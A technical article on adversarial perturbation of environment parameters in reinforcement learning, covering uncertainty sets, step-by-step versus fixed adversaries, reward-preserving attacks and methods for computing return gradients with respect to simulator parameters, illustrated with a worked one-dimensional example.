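# Adversarial perturbation of environment parameters in reinforcement learning: finding sensitive states and training for robustness

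## How a policy's performance depends on its environment's parameters

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Much of this learning happens in simulators, where someone has to set environment parameters such as the mass of a robot's leg, the friction of the floor, and the strength of gravity. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which suits the parameter values used during training (the nominal values) but may do badly at others. Adversarial perturbation of environment parameters means deliberately searching for the values that most reduce a policy's performance, either to find out how fragile the policy is or to train it to withstand them.

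In an early test, reported in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Morimoto and Doya trained two controllers to swing up a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01 and hold it upright. One was a standard controller, and the other trained against a simulated disturbance. Both succeeded, and the standard controller needed fewer swings. When they raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, the standard controller could no longer get the pendulum up, but the other still could. The test used only one altered setting, far from the original, so it is too coarse to show where the standard controller began to fail.

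The problem is still open. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, also begin by noting that policies often fail when the dynamics differ from training. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared 14 methods built for robustness with 6 standard ones under 220 disturbances of many kinds. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher under mild disturbances and 5.1 points higher under severe ones, on a scale where 100 marks a fixed reference return for the task. Both groups got worse as the disturbances grew.

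### States, rewards and the critic

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, which for the pendulum is its angle and angular velocity. The policy π picks an action a, here a torque. The environment then moves to a next state s′ and produces a reward r, a number that measures how well the task is going. The move may be partly random, in which case the model gives a probability for each possible s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

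Rewards arrive over time, so we need a way to add them up. The return of an episode is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The value V(s) is the return to expect when the policy starts from state s. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation: V(s) equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A close relative, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s, whatever the policy would have preferred, and following the policy from then on.

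In a realistic task nobody can compute Q exactly, so many algorithms train a second neural network, the critic, to estimate it from experience. That experience comes from particular parameter values, so a critic trained only on data from a 1 kg pendulum has no evidence about a 3 kg one.

### A family of environments

Describing changes in an environment's parameters requires more than one Markov decision process. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a family of them, indexed by a vector c of environment parameters called the context. A contextual Markov decision process consists of a set of possible contexts, a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that maps each c to a Markov decision process with those states and actions.

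Papers differ on what c may touch. In the 2015 definition it can change the transitions, the rewards and the distribution of starting states. Beukman and colleagues, in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), hold the reward fixed and vary only the dynamics. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, let c enter both the transitions and the reward, so a goal (the speed at which a simulated cheetah should run, say) counts as a parameter alongside gravity or mass. They also assume that c stays constant within an episode. Their notation for the expected return is

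J(π, c) = E[ Σ γᵗ Rₜᶜ ],

the average, over starting states and over any randomness in the policy and the environment, of the discounted rewards that π collects when the parameters are c.

When the policy π is fixed, its performance J is a function of the environment parameters c. An adversary looks for values of c where J is low, and the gradient of J with respect to c gives the slope of this function.

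Telling the policy the value of c does not solve the problem if c never varies in training, because the network cannot learn what that input means. Chapman and colleagues append c to the policy's input, but their plain baseline, which trained at a single value of c, still did worse than its competitors over most of the other values they tried. On a real robot, c may also be unknown, since often nobody has measured the friction of the next floor.

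### A worked example

Most questions about parameter perturbation already come up in a system with one state variable, one action and one parameter. Let the next state be

s′ = c·s + a,

let the policy be a = −k·s, let the reward be −s², and let γ = 0.9. The task is to keep s near zero. The parameter c says how strongly the state persists or grows when left alone, and its nominal value is 1. The number k is the policy's gain, how hard it pushes back. This policy does not see c.

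Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives s′ = (c − k)·s. Write m = c − k. After t steps the state is mᵗ·s, the reward is −m²ᵗ·s², and the discounted sum is a geometric series:

V = −s² (1 + γm² + γ²m⁴ + …) = −s² / (1 − γm²).

The formula holds as long as γm² stays below 1. Take k = 0.5 and s = 1. At the nominal c = 1 we have m = 0.5 and γm² = 0.225, so V = −1/0.775 = −1.290. If every episode starts at s = 1, this is also J(π, c). Here is what happens to the same policy at other values of c:

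| c | m | Return from s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.000 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.088 |
| 1.0 (nominal) | 0.5 | −1.290 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | −1.789 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | −3.690 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | −10.000 |
| 1.55 | 1.05 | −129.0 |

Lowering c by 0.2 improves the return by 0.20, while raising it by 0.2 reduces the return by 0.50. Above about c = 1.554, the series diverges and the return is no longer finite. The return falls faster as c increases, so testing only c = 0.8 and c = 1.2 would make the policy seem less sensitive to c than it is.

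The gain k = 0.5 is deliberately not the best one for c = 1. A policy with k = 1 sends the state to zero in one step and scores −1. It also does far better at c = 1.5, where it scores −1.290 and the k = 0.5 policy scores −10. But at c = 0, k = 1 scores −10 and k = 0.5 scores −1.290. The parameter values that cause poor performance depend on the policy, so a list of "hard environments" drawn up for one policy may be of little use for another.

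### What an adversary can perturb

The environment's parameters are one of several elements an attack can disturb. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) sort attacks by the element disturbed and illustrate them with a self-driving car. The table simplifies their scheme to four entries and adds a parameter example. The right-hand column gives the next state in the worked example after a disturbance of size δ. Without the disturbance, the next state would be m·s.

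| Target | In a car | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A sensor gives a false reading, and the road itself does not change | m·s − k·δ |
| Action | The wheels turn by a slightly different angle from the one the policy chose | m·s + δ |
| State | Nearby cars shift position after the policy's move, before its next decision | m·s + δ |
| Environment parameters | The road has less grip for the whole drive | m·s + δ·s |

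An observation attack affects the outcome only by changing the policy's actions. In the example, its effect is proportional to k, and a policy that ignored its input would be immune but useless. The other three directly change what physically happens.

In the bottom row δ multiplies the state, so an error in c has no effect at s = 0 and ten times as much effect at s = 10 as at s = 1. We can therefore call a state sensitive if a small change in the parameters there changes the expected return a lot. The error also recurs at every step, with an effect that depends on the current state. Morimoto and Doya noted that modelling errors in general can cause strongly correlated disturbances, so treating these as independent random noise may be wrong.

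Researchers sometimes use one kind of perturbation as a stand-in for another. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) mentions disturbing the actions to approximate unknown changes in the dynamics. In the worked example the substitution is exact, because an adversary that adds δ·s to each action has the same effect as a change of δ in c. A real robot can vary in more ways than it has motors, so a disturbance on the joint torques cannot reproduce every effect of a longer leg. Schott and colleagues note that attacks through the action can produce only a limited range of altered dynamics.

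Benchmarks use broader categories than the fourth row of the table, which makes their results harder to use here. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has an "environment-disruptor" that can lengthen a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5, but it also covers wind, human interference and altered rewards. The "dynamics shift" of Chen and colleagues includes external pushes as well as friction and gravity. Dynamics shifts did the most damage in both tasks where they combined several sources of disturbance, a hopping robot and a pushing arm. But a policy that controls a robot from camera images and instructions kept 95% of its performance under their largest change of gravity and only 33% under their largest image blur, so physics parameters may not be the first thing to test in a robot that steers by camera.

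### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers addressed this problem first, developing robust control from the late 1970s to design controllers that tolerate errors in the model of the machine. Its best-known form, H-infinity control, treats a modelling error as a disturbance fed into the system and keeps the worst-case amplification from disturbance to resulting error under a fixed bound. Morimoto and Doya adapted this to reinforcement learning as a game between an actor, which picks the controls, and a "disturber", which picks the disturbance and is penalised for making it large. On a linearised pendulum, their learned value function converged to the analytical solution from control theory, which is quadratic in the state, as in the worked example.

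*Taming the Adversary* (2026), whose method also borrows from H-infinity control, points out that an adversary with no penalty on the size of its disturbance can worsen the agent's performance without limit by enlarging the disturbance, and that learning then becomes unstable. When the adversary picks parameters, an uncertainty set restrains it by fixing the range of values it may choose from.

Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), observe that traditional robust control is concerned with stability whatever the reward, whereas robust reinforcement learning is concerned with the return. A stable policy can still have a poor return. In the worked example, the policy with k = 0.5 is stable for every c strictly between −0.5 and 1.5, meaning that the state shrinks towards zero. At c = 1.4, which is within this range, its return is almost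 three times as bad as the nominal one.

Some of the early work on this problem came from operations research. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warned that optimal solutions are very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often poorly estimated in practice, and gave an algorithm for finite problems that guards against estimation errors. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, assigned a set of possible transition laws to each state-action pair. He proved that the usual dynamic programming methods carry over if these sets are rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose a law separately for each pair. But a physical parameter such as a robot's mass has the same value in every state, so an adversary that chooses separately for each pair could construct an environment that no single value of c produces.

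The use of gradients comes from adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. The simplest way to find one, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input and takes one step along it. Schott and colleagues recount that by 2017, researchers had shown that the same attacks work on deep reinforcement learning policies when applied to the observation instead of an image. Also in 2017, Pinto and colleagues, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy together with an adversary that applies forces to the system. They reasoned that a difference in friction or mass between training and use can be seen as an extra force. A gradient attack on the parameters themselves replaces the image with c and the loss with the negative of the return.

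Chapman and colleagues used derivatives with respect to c to make training samples for nearby parameter values, and tested this method. One sentence in their conclusion suggests that the same gradient information could highlight states that are sensitive to the parameters, so that training could concentrate around those states or use adversarial perturbations of the context. For the perturbations, they cite *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta et al., 2020). The sentence gives no measure of sensitivity and no algorithm, and they did not test the idea. It contains two claims, and either could easily be true without the other. The first is that a large gradient at a state marks a place where changed parameters will actually greatly reduce the policy's performance. The second is that extra training there, or training against parameters that the gradient picks out, makes the policy more robust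 to such changes.

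## Choosing which parameters may change, how far and when

Before computing any gradient, a practitioner has to decide which environment parameters c includes, how far each may move from its nominal value, and whether they may move during an episode. These decisions define the uncertainty set U. They also settle what counts as a robust policy, because the worst-case return of a policy π is

min J(π, c) over all c in U.

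In the worked example, the policy with gain k = 0.5 has a worst-case return of −1.789 if c can lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and −10 if the upper limit is 1.5.

### Which parameters, and over what range

The natural candidates are parameters that will differ between the simulator and the real system, or between real systems. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors and a single arm whose dynamics change as it ages.

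Leaving a parameter out can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the motor in the worked example may be weaker than its specification. The next state is then s′ = c·s + b·a, where b is nominally 1. The policy a = −k·s now gives m = c − b·k, and the return from s = 1 is still −1/(1 − γm²). If c can lie between 0.95 and 1.05 and b stays at 1, the worst return for k = 0.5 is −1.374. If b can also fall to 0.6, the worst return is −2.025.

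Including every parameter takes a lot of compute, though. A grid with ten values per parameter has 1,000 points for three parameters and 10 billion for ten. Some parameters also duplicate each other's effects. For this policy, raising c by 0.1 has exactly the same effect as lowering b by 0.2, so data collected with k = 0.5 is not enough to tell which of them changed.

Where measurements exist, they can set the range. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes building the uncertainty set from confidence intervals around estimated transition probabilities. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true environment, the policy has at least a 95% chance of doing at least as well there as in its worst case over the set. This holds only for the true worst case, and a search that misses the worst parameters overestimates the worst-case return.

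### Units and shapes

The gradient of the return depends on the parameters' units, because each derivative measures the effect of a one-unit change. At the nominal values, with k = 0.5, the derivative of the return with respect to m is −2γm/(1 − γm²)² = −1.498. Since m = c − 0.5b, the derivative is −1.498 with respect to c and +0.749 with respect to b, so c matters twice as much per unit. If an engineer records the motor's strength, b, as a percentage, the derivative for b drops to 0.00749 and c looks 200 times as important, although the physics is the same.

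The usual remedy is to measure each change as a fraction of the largest plausible change to that parameter. If c is uncertain by 0.05 and b by 0.4, the scaled derivatives are −0.075 for c and +0.300 for b, so b now matters four times as much as c.

Suppose the adversary can move anywhere within an ellipse with half-widths of 0.05 in c and 0.4 in b, which is a ball in scaled units. Following the unscaled gradient to the edge leads to c = 1.050 and b = 0.975, where the return is −1.398. Following the scaled gradient leads to c = 1.012 and b = 0.612, where the return is −1.814. The unscaled attack uses up its allowance on c, which can change only slightly, so it makes the policy look more robust than it is.

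A box with the same half-widths allows both parameters to reach their limits together. Its worst corner, c = 1.05 and b = 0.6, gives the −2.025 found above. A ball suits independent errors that are unlikely to all be extreme at once. The choice matters more with more parameters, because a corner of a ten-parameter box is about 3.2 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. An advantage of a box is that if the return only rises or only falls with each parameter throughout it, the signs of the derivatives identify the worst corner, whatever the units. But an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes concerns a problem whose worst transition probabilities lie inside the set, so checking the corners is not always enough.

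The same scaling problem affects any sensitivity measure that uses distances. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) standardises states and actions before estimating how quickly the reward, dynamics and critic change, so that quantities with large physical scales do not dominate.

Domain randomization instead trains the agent for a good average return over a probability distribution of c, so rare bad values have little effect. An unbounded distribution, such as the normal distribution, also has no worst case unless it is truncated, for example to the region that holds 95% of the probability.

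### Fixed for an episode, or free to change at every step

An adversary may pick c once, before the episode starts, or pick a new value at every step. The step-by-step adversary is at least as strong, because it can always pick the same value again:

lowest return over all sequences c₀, c₁, c₂, … ≤ lowest return over all constant c.

Being able to change a parameter between steps doesn't always help the adversary. In the worked example, the same value of c, the one that makes |m| largest, does the most damage at every step.

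In other systems the extra freedom matters a great deal. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, a single action, and a reward of 1 whenever the system stays where it is. One transition law sends the system to state A from anywhere, another sends it to state B, and the uncertainty set contains these two laws and all their mixtures. By alternating between the two laws, the adversary makes the system switch states at every step, so the return is 0. If the adversary must keep to one mixture, the lowest return it can force with γ = 0.9 is about 4.99, out of a possible 10.

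Changing the parameters at every step is closely related to sa-rectangularity, Iyengar's assumption that the adversary chooses separately for each pair of state and action. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states. Uncertainty sets defined by physical parameters usually satisfy neither. But Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary may pick a new mass at every step, after seeing the state and the action, a stationary policy (one that looks only at the current state) has the same worst-case return as it would over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the original transition laws. So a method that allows c to change freely at every step in effect assumes sa-rectangularity, even if its uncertainty set is just a range of masses.

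Some published results show that the gap between the two adversaries disappears, but they depend on rectangularity. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, recall that the two problems are equivalent for rectangular sets and stationary policies. *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty* (2021) cites a result of Nilim and El Ghaoui that, with discounting, the gap in optimal value vanishes as the horizon grows. The set in the two-state example is not rectangular, and the gap of 4.99 remains over an infinite horizon.

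For a robot whose mass stays constant during an episode, the step-by-step worst case is therefore a safe lower bound that may be far too pessimistic. Computing the exact worst case for a constant parameter can be much harder, which is one reason many methods use the step-by-step version.

### Limiting how fast the parameters move

An adversary that can change the parameters only slowly falls between these extremes. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) lets the parameter vector move a distance of at most L in each step. For example, a pendulum's rod can wear or stretch gradually, but its length can't change suddenly. If L is 0, the parameters keep their starting values, and if L is large enough, the limit has no effect.

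What the adversary can do next now depends on the current value of c, so the value function needs c as an input as well as s. At each step the adversary picks a change Δ no longer than L, and the value satisfies

V(s, c) = max over the policy's choice, min over Δ, of E[ r + γV(s′, c + Δ) ].

Zouitine and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges if the policy receives c as input. Otherwise, the guarantee no longer holds, and there may be no optimal policy that depends on the state alone.

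They tested the idea on five simulated robots with three uncertain parameters each, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. They added the rate limit to two existing methods, including M2TD3, Tanabe and colleagues' method for training against the worst parameters. The table gives average scores over the five robots, scaled so that TD3, a standard algorithm trained at the nominal parameters, scores 0 and ordinary M2TD3 scores 1.

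| Training | Policy's input | Slow change, worst case | Fixed, worst case | Fixed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | State | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 | State and parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Domain randomization | State | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Rate-limited M2TD3 | State | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Rate-limited M2TD3 | State, previous state and action | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Rate-limited M2TD3 | State and parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

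For the slow-change test, they trained a new adversary against each finished policy, with L = 0.001, so crossing a parameter's full range would take at least 1,000 steps. For the fixed tests, they ran each policy on a grid of 1,000 parameter settings. The rate limit clearly helped against slow change and on average. It made no visible difference in the fixed worst case, where the results, 1.02 ± 0.68 and 1.00 ± 1.01, differed by much less than their reported spreads. On this evidence, a practitioner who cares about the worst constant mass has little reason to prefer the rate-limited version.

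*TCRL* (2026) later applied the idea to attacks on the observations, rather than on the environment's parameters, in tasks with safety constraints. It limits how much the attack can change between steps. At each step, this limit increases by a fraction of the size of the previous perturbation, so it can never shrink.

### Policies that see or infer the parameters

So far the policy in the worked example has used the same gain k for every c. With b back at 1, a policy that observes c can set k = c and bring the state to zero in one step. A policy that doesn't observe c but stores the last step can calculate c = (s′ − a)/s, because the example has no noise. It starts with k = 1 and then sets k to the last value of c it calculated. The next table compares the worst-case returns of these options from s = 1 when c can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5.

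| Policy | c fixed | c moves by at most 0.1 per step | c changes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: k = 1 throughout | −1.290 | −1.290 | −1.290 |
| Infers c from the last step | −1.225 | −1.227 | −3.250 |
| Sees the current c | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Inferring c helps the policy as long as the last value of c predicts the next one well. When c can change freely, the adversary alternates between 0.5 and 1.5, so a policy that relies on inference always prepares for the wrong value and does worse than a cautious one.

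Grand-Clément shows the same contrast in a small problem where one of two actions leads to a reward and the adversary secretly decides which. If the adversary's choice is fixed and γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory picks an action by coin toss each time and earns 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first action, sees where that action leads, and then keeps to the right one earns 4.29. If the adversary can change its choice each time, memory doesn't help, and tossing a coin each time is optimal.

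Knowing the parameters helps less reliably with neural networks. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) trained policies on varied versions of four tasks. Some policies did not see the varied parameter, some received its value, and some inferred it with an extra network that condensed past transitions into a short vector. They either trained this network to predict the next state or, in their own method, trained it together with the policy. They measured progress by the area under the reward curve in the training environments, averaged over ten runs.

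In a task where a car has to climb a hill, policies that were not given the engine power scored 1,722, policies that were given it scored 1,104,599, and the paper's method scored 510,677. Engine power could be negative, so a policy that did not know it probably could not tell which way the car would go. When the parameter was the torso mass of a four-legged robot, policies without it scored 57,552, policies that were given it scored −20,673, and the paper's method scored 62,282. A policy can in principle ignore an input it does not need, so the poor result with the true mass reflects a difficulty in learning. These are training scores over many parameter values, so they do not show how the policies would perform in the worst case.

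Zouitine and colleagues' robot results in the earlier table are similarly mixed. Giving the policy the previous state and action lowered the rate-limited method's score on all three tests. Giving it the true parameters raised the slow-change score only from 2.90 to 3.07, and that gain came from one robot, the hopper. Without the hopper, giving the policy the parameters lowers the average from 2.34 to 1.89.

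### Sets that are too wide

If c in the worked example can lie anywhere between −0.2 and 2.2, every gain k has a worst-case return of minus infinity, because some c in the range makes |m| at least 1.2 and the return diverges. The worst case then gives no basis for choosing between gains in training. But a policy that infers a fixed c from the last step has a worst-case return of −2.296 over the same range, so whether a set is too wide depends partly on the policy's observations and memory.

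Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same problem with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance makes crossing the bridge almost impossible. If there is another route, a robust agent should learn to take it. If the bridge is the only route, the agent can't learn anything against a full-strength adversary, and an adversary weak enough to let it cross provides little training elsewhere.

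Their solution is to vary the strength of the attack with the situation. For each state and action, take the best return achievable without an attack, Q_nominal, and the best achievable against the strongest attack in the uncertainty set, Q_worst. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy that has adapted to it can still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q_nominal − Q_worst).

If the two values are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the adversary must choose parameters under which a return of 68 is still achievable. With α = 0, only the uncertainty set restricts the adversary, and with α = 1, it may not lower the best achievable return at all.

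Nobody can compute these best returns for a large task, so Schott and colleagues estimate them using a slowly updated copy of the policy in place of the perfectly adapted one, and a critic that takes the strength of the attack as an additional input. They take the direction of the perturbation from an existing attack method, use the critic to evaluate 40 candidate strengths, and find the largest that satisfies the condition. The strength they apply is random and only occasionally exceeds that limit, so the critic also trains on attacks that are too strong.

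The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with attacks on its observations and three training runs per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained at a constant attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but the policy trained with α = 0.6 had higher returns both with and without attacks. In further tests with other attacks, some policies trained for one strength slightly beat the α = 0.6 policy at that strength but did worse under stronger attacks or none.

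The evidence on changed dynamics is much more limited. It comes from a small grid world with known transition probabilities, where the agent must reach a goal without entering cells that end the episode with a penalty. Ordinary robust planning produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the reward-preserving version with α = 0.3 reached the goal. The adversary altered the transition probabilities separately for each state and action.

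Reward-preserving attacks still require a sensible uncertainty set. Schott and colleagues prove that if the set is so wide that the strongest attack wipes out all reward everywhere, the worst reward-preserving attack has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. The policy that is best without attacks then remains best under attack, so the agent has no reason to prefer a safer route. With a narrower set, the agent switches to a safer action roughly when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in nominal return (1.5 times for α = 0.6).

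They also wrote down a version for physical parameters but did not test it. It shifts each parameter up or down from its nominal value by an adjustable amount. Parameters that stay constant would pose an additional difficulty. Wind can be strong in open country and weak on the bridge, but a robot's mass is the same in both places, so the most fragile state on the route would limit how far the adversary could change the mass.

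## Computing gradients with respect to environment parameters

The gradient dJ/dc tells a practitioner which small change in the environment parameters lowers a policy's return fastest. The worked example has an exact answer to compare the practical methods with. Because m = c − k, the derivative with respect to c equals the earlier one with respect to m, here for any s:

dV/dc = −2γm·s² / (1 − γm²)².

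Two evaluations of the return V confirm that its derivative with respect to c is −1.498 at k = 0.5, s = 1 and c = 1. V is −1.30564 at c = 1.01 and −1.27566 at c = 0.99, and the difference divided by 0.02 is −1.499.

### How far a local slope reaches

The slope at c = 1 describes the return only near c = 1. Extrapolating to c = 1.4 gives −1.290 − 0.4 × 1.498 = −1.890, but the true return is −3.690. At about c = 1.554, where the true return diverges, the extrapolation gives a finite −2.120. It is also too high for smaller c. At c = 0.5 it gives −0.541, which no policy could achieve because the first reward from s = 1 is −1.

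A zero derivative can also be misleading. At c = 0.5, m = 0 and the derivative is zero, but changing c by 1 in either direction lowers the return from −1 to −10.

Theoretical work often assumes that such cases do not occur. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026), which includes tests on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, assumes that the loss is differentiable and Lipschitz in the perturbed quantity, meaning its slope never exceeds some fixed bound. In the worked example, the slope has no such bound near c = 1.554.

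### Differentiating through the simulator

Suppose the simulator computes s′ = f(s, a, c) and the policy picks a = π(s). A change in c affects the next state directly, and also indirectly, because the current state and action already differ from what they would have been. Adding up the two effects gives a recursion that starts from ds₀/dc = 0:

dsₜ₊₁/dc = (∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂a · ∂π/∂s) · dsₜ/dc + ∂f/∂c.

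If the policy sees c, there is an extra term, ∂f/∂a · ∂π/∂c. The derivative of the return then adds up the effects on the rewards:

dV/dc = Σ γᵗ [ drₜ/dsₜ · dsₜ/dc + ∂rₜ/∂c ],

where drₜ/dsₜ includes any effect of the state on the reward through the action. (A policy that sees c again needs an extra term if the reward depends on the action.)

In the worked example, the bracketed term in the recursion is c − k = m = 0.5 and ∂f/∂c = s, so each step multiplies the previous sensitivity by 0.5 and adds the current state.

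| t | State | dsₜ/dc | Contribution to dV/dc | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.900 | −0.900 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.405 | −1.305 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.75 | −0.137 | −1.442 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | −0.041 | −1.483 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.3125 | −0.012 | −1.494 |

For physical parameters, ∂f/∂c is often simple. In *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, Deng (2026) trains policies on a point mass whose new velocity is v(1 − d·Δt) + F·Δt/M, where d is the damping, F the force, M the mass and Δt the time step. Deng differentiates only with respect to the policy's parameters, but the derivative of the new velocity is also easy to compute for the mass (−F·Δt/M²) and the damping (−v·Δt). An error in the mass therefore changes the new velocity more when the policy pushes hard, and an error in the damping changes it more when the object is moving fast.

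This method requires a simulator that supplies derivatives, such as Brax or MJX, and the environment parameters c must be an input to the differentiated computation. Any step that fails to pass on a needed derivative breaks the gradient calculation, so each step is worth checking. In Deng's robot-arm task, for example, the interface between the physics engine and the learning code returns the derivative of the reward with respect to the action, but not the derivative of the gripper's position.

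The gradient can be computed in forward or reverse mode. The survey *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes forward mode as carrying ds/dc along with the simulation, as in the table. The computation grows with the number of parameters, but forward mode does not need a record of earlier states. Reverse mode works backwards from the return. It takes about the same amount of computation however many parameters there are, but it needs the whole trajectory, either stored or recomputed from saved states. Training a policy with thousands of weights therefore calls for reverse mode. For three masses and a friction coefficient, forward mode is usually fast enough and avoids the memory problem.

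Two differentiable simulators with the same physics can return different gradients. Many simulators find the next state by solving an equation approximately, in a fixed number of iterations. The software can differentiate either the iterations it ran or the exact solution they were approaching. Shu and colleagues compared the two gradients on a chain of 24 masses joined by 23 springs, with each spring's stiffness as a parameter. With the stiffest springs and one to ten iterations, the gradients were nearly at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them fell to between 0.1 and 0.3). They agreed only after hundreds of iterations.

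The effect on optimisation was less consistent. The same team used both gradients to recover unknown stiffnesses on a shorter chain, over 40 random problems. When the target motion came from a fully solved simulation and the fit used two solver iterations per step, fitting with the derivative of the executed computation left a median of 0.4% of the initial error, and fitting with the other gradient left 89%. When the target came from the same two-iteration solver, they could not tell which gradient did better. An adversary meant to lower the return in the simulator as it runs should use the derivative of the executed computation. Comparing the software's gradient with finite differences, at the solver settings used in training, shows whether it is that derivative.

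### Differentiating a critic

A critic Q(s, a, c) that takes the parameters c as an input can supply a gradient without further simulation. For a policy that does not see c, the gradient is the average of ∂Q/∂c over starting states, with a = π(s). For a policy that sees c, we add ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂c inside the average. One backward pass through a network usually takes much less computation than an episode, so an adversary can compute this gradient at every training step, as M2TD3 does. The simulation is needed earlier, because the critic has to learn from data in which c varies.

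If c never varies, the gradient means nothing. Suppose a critic for the worked example has the form

−1.290·s² + w·(c − 1)·s².

When all the training data come from c = 1, the second term is always zero, so every value of w fits perfectly. The derivative at s = 1 is w, so it could be large or have the wrong sign.

Varying c in training helps, but a critic can predict returns accurately and still have the wrong slope in c. For example, a critic whose output is the true return plus 0.02·sin(100(c − 1)) is never wrong by more than 0.02, or about 1.5% of the return at c = 1, so it would do very well on an ordinary test of its predictions. But the error adds 2 to the slope at c = 1, changing it from −1.498 to +0.502. An adversary following this gradient would lower c and make the policy's task easier. The mistake isn't visible in the output, because the critic returns the same number each time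 it is evaluated.

A critic can also contribute through its slope with respect to the state, which it can learn from data at a single value of c. Differentiating the Bellman equation for a policy that does not see c gives

dV/dc = Σ γᵗ [ ∂rₜ/∂c + γ·V′(sₜ₊₁)·∂f/∂c ],

where V′ is the derivative of the value with respect to the state. The simulator supplies only the one-step derivatives, and the critic accounts for everything that happens later. Chapman and colleagues assume that the agent observes one-step derivatives of this kind at every transition, and they leave the effect of noise in them to future work. In the worked example V′(s′) = −2s′/0.775, and the sum comes to −1.498. Using only the slope of the next reward, −2s′, gives −1.161, because it ignores all later effects.

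The formula depends on the critic having the right slope, and Deng's experiments suggest that this is a weakness. Deng cut long episodes into segments, differentiated only within each one, and added an estimate of the later return at the end. With short segments, training collapsed when a critic supplied the estimate, but performance declined gradually when the estimate came from the rewards recorded later, which contribute no slope. A poor slope is a likely cause of the collapse, because the critic contributes most to the gradient when segments are short. Such a slope may do more harm than leaving out later effects altogether. These gradients were for policy parameters, but the critic would enter a gradient for c in the same way.

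### Finite differences and random directions

If the simulator is a black box whose parameters can be set, the simplest method is to run it on both sides of the current value:

dJ/dc ≈ [ J(π, c + h) − J(π, c − h) ] / 2h.

This method takes two batches of episodes per parameter, so three parameters need six batches. It needs no derivatives and measures the simulator's actual behavior.

Choosing h is difficult because a smaller step gives a more accurate estimate when returns are noise-free but amplifies any noise in them. In the worked example, h = 0.01 gives −1.499 and h = 0.1 gives −1.555. If the returns of individual episodes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the estimate with N episodes on each side is 0.1/(h√(2N)). Reducing it to 0.05 takes 20,000 episodes on each side for h = 0.01 but only 200 for h = 0.1. Using the same starting states and random seeds on both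 sides cancels much of this noise, as long as a small change in c does not make the paired episodes diverge completely.

A variant changes all the parameters at once, in random directions. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, used it to find damaging simulator parameters during training. They draw a vector ξ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every direction, run the policy at c + ξ, and average:

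dJ/dc ≈ (1/σ²) · E[ ξ · J(π, c + ξ) ].

The proof expands J as a Taylor series and drops the terms beyond second order. Without that step, the formula gives the gradient of a smoothed return, averaged over normally distributed parameter values around c. In the worked example this average is not finite, because the normal distribution puts some probability on values above 1.554. Real episodes end after a finite number of steps, which keeps the average finite, but a few rare episodes with very poor returns can still dominate the estimate.

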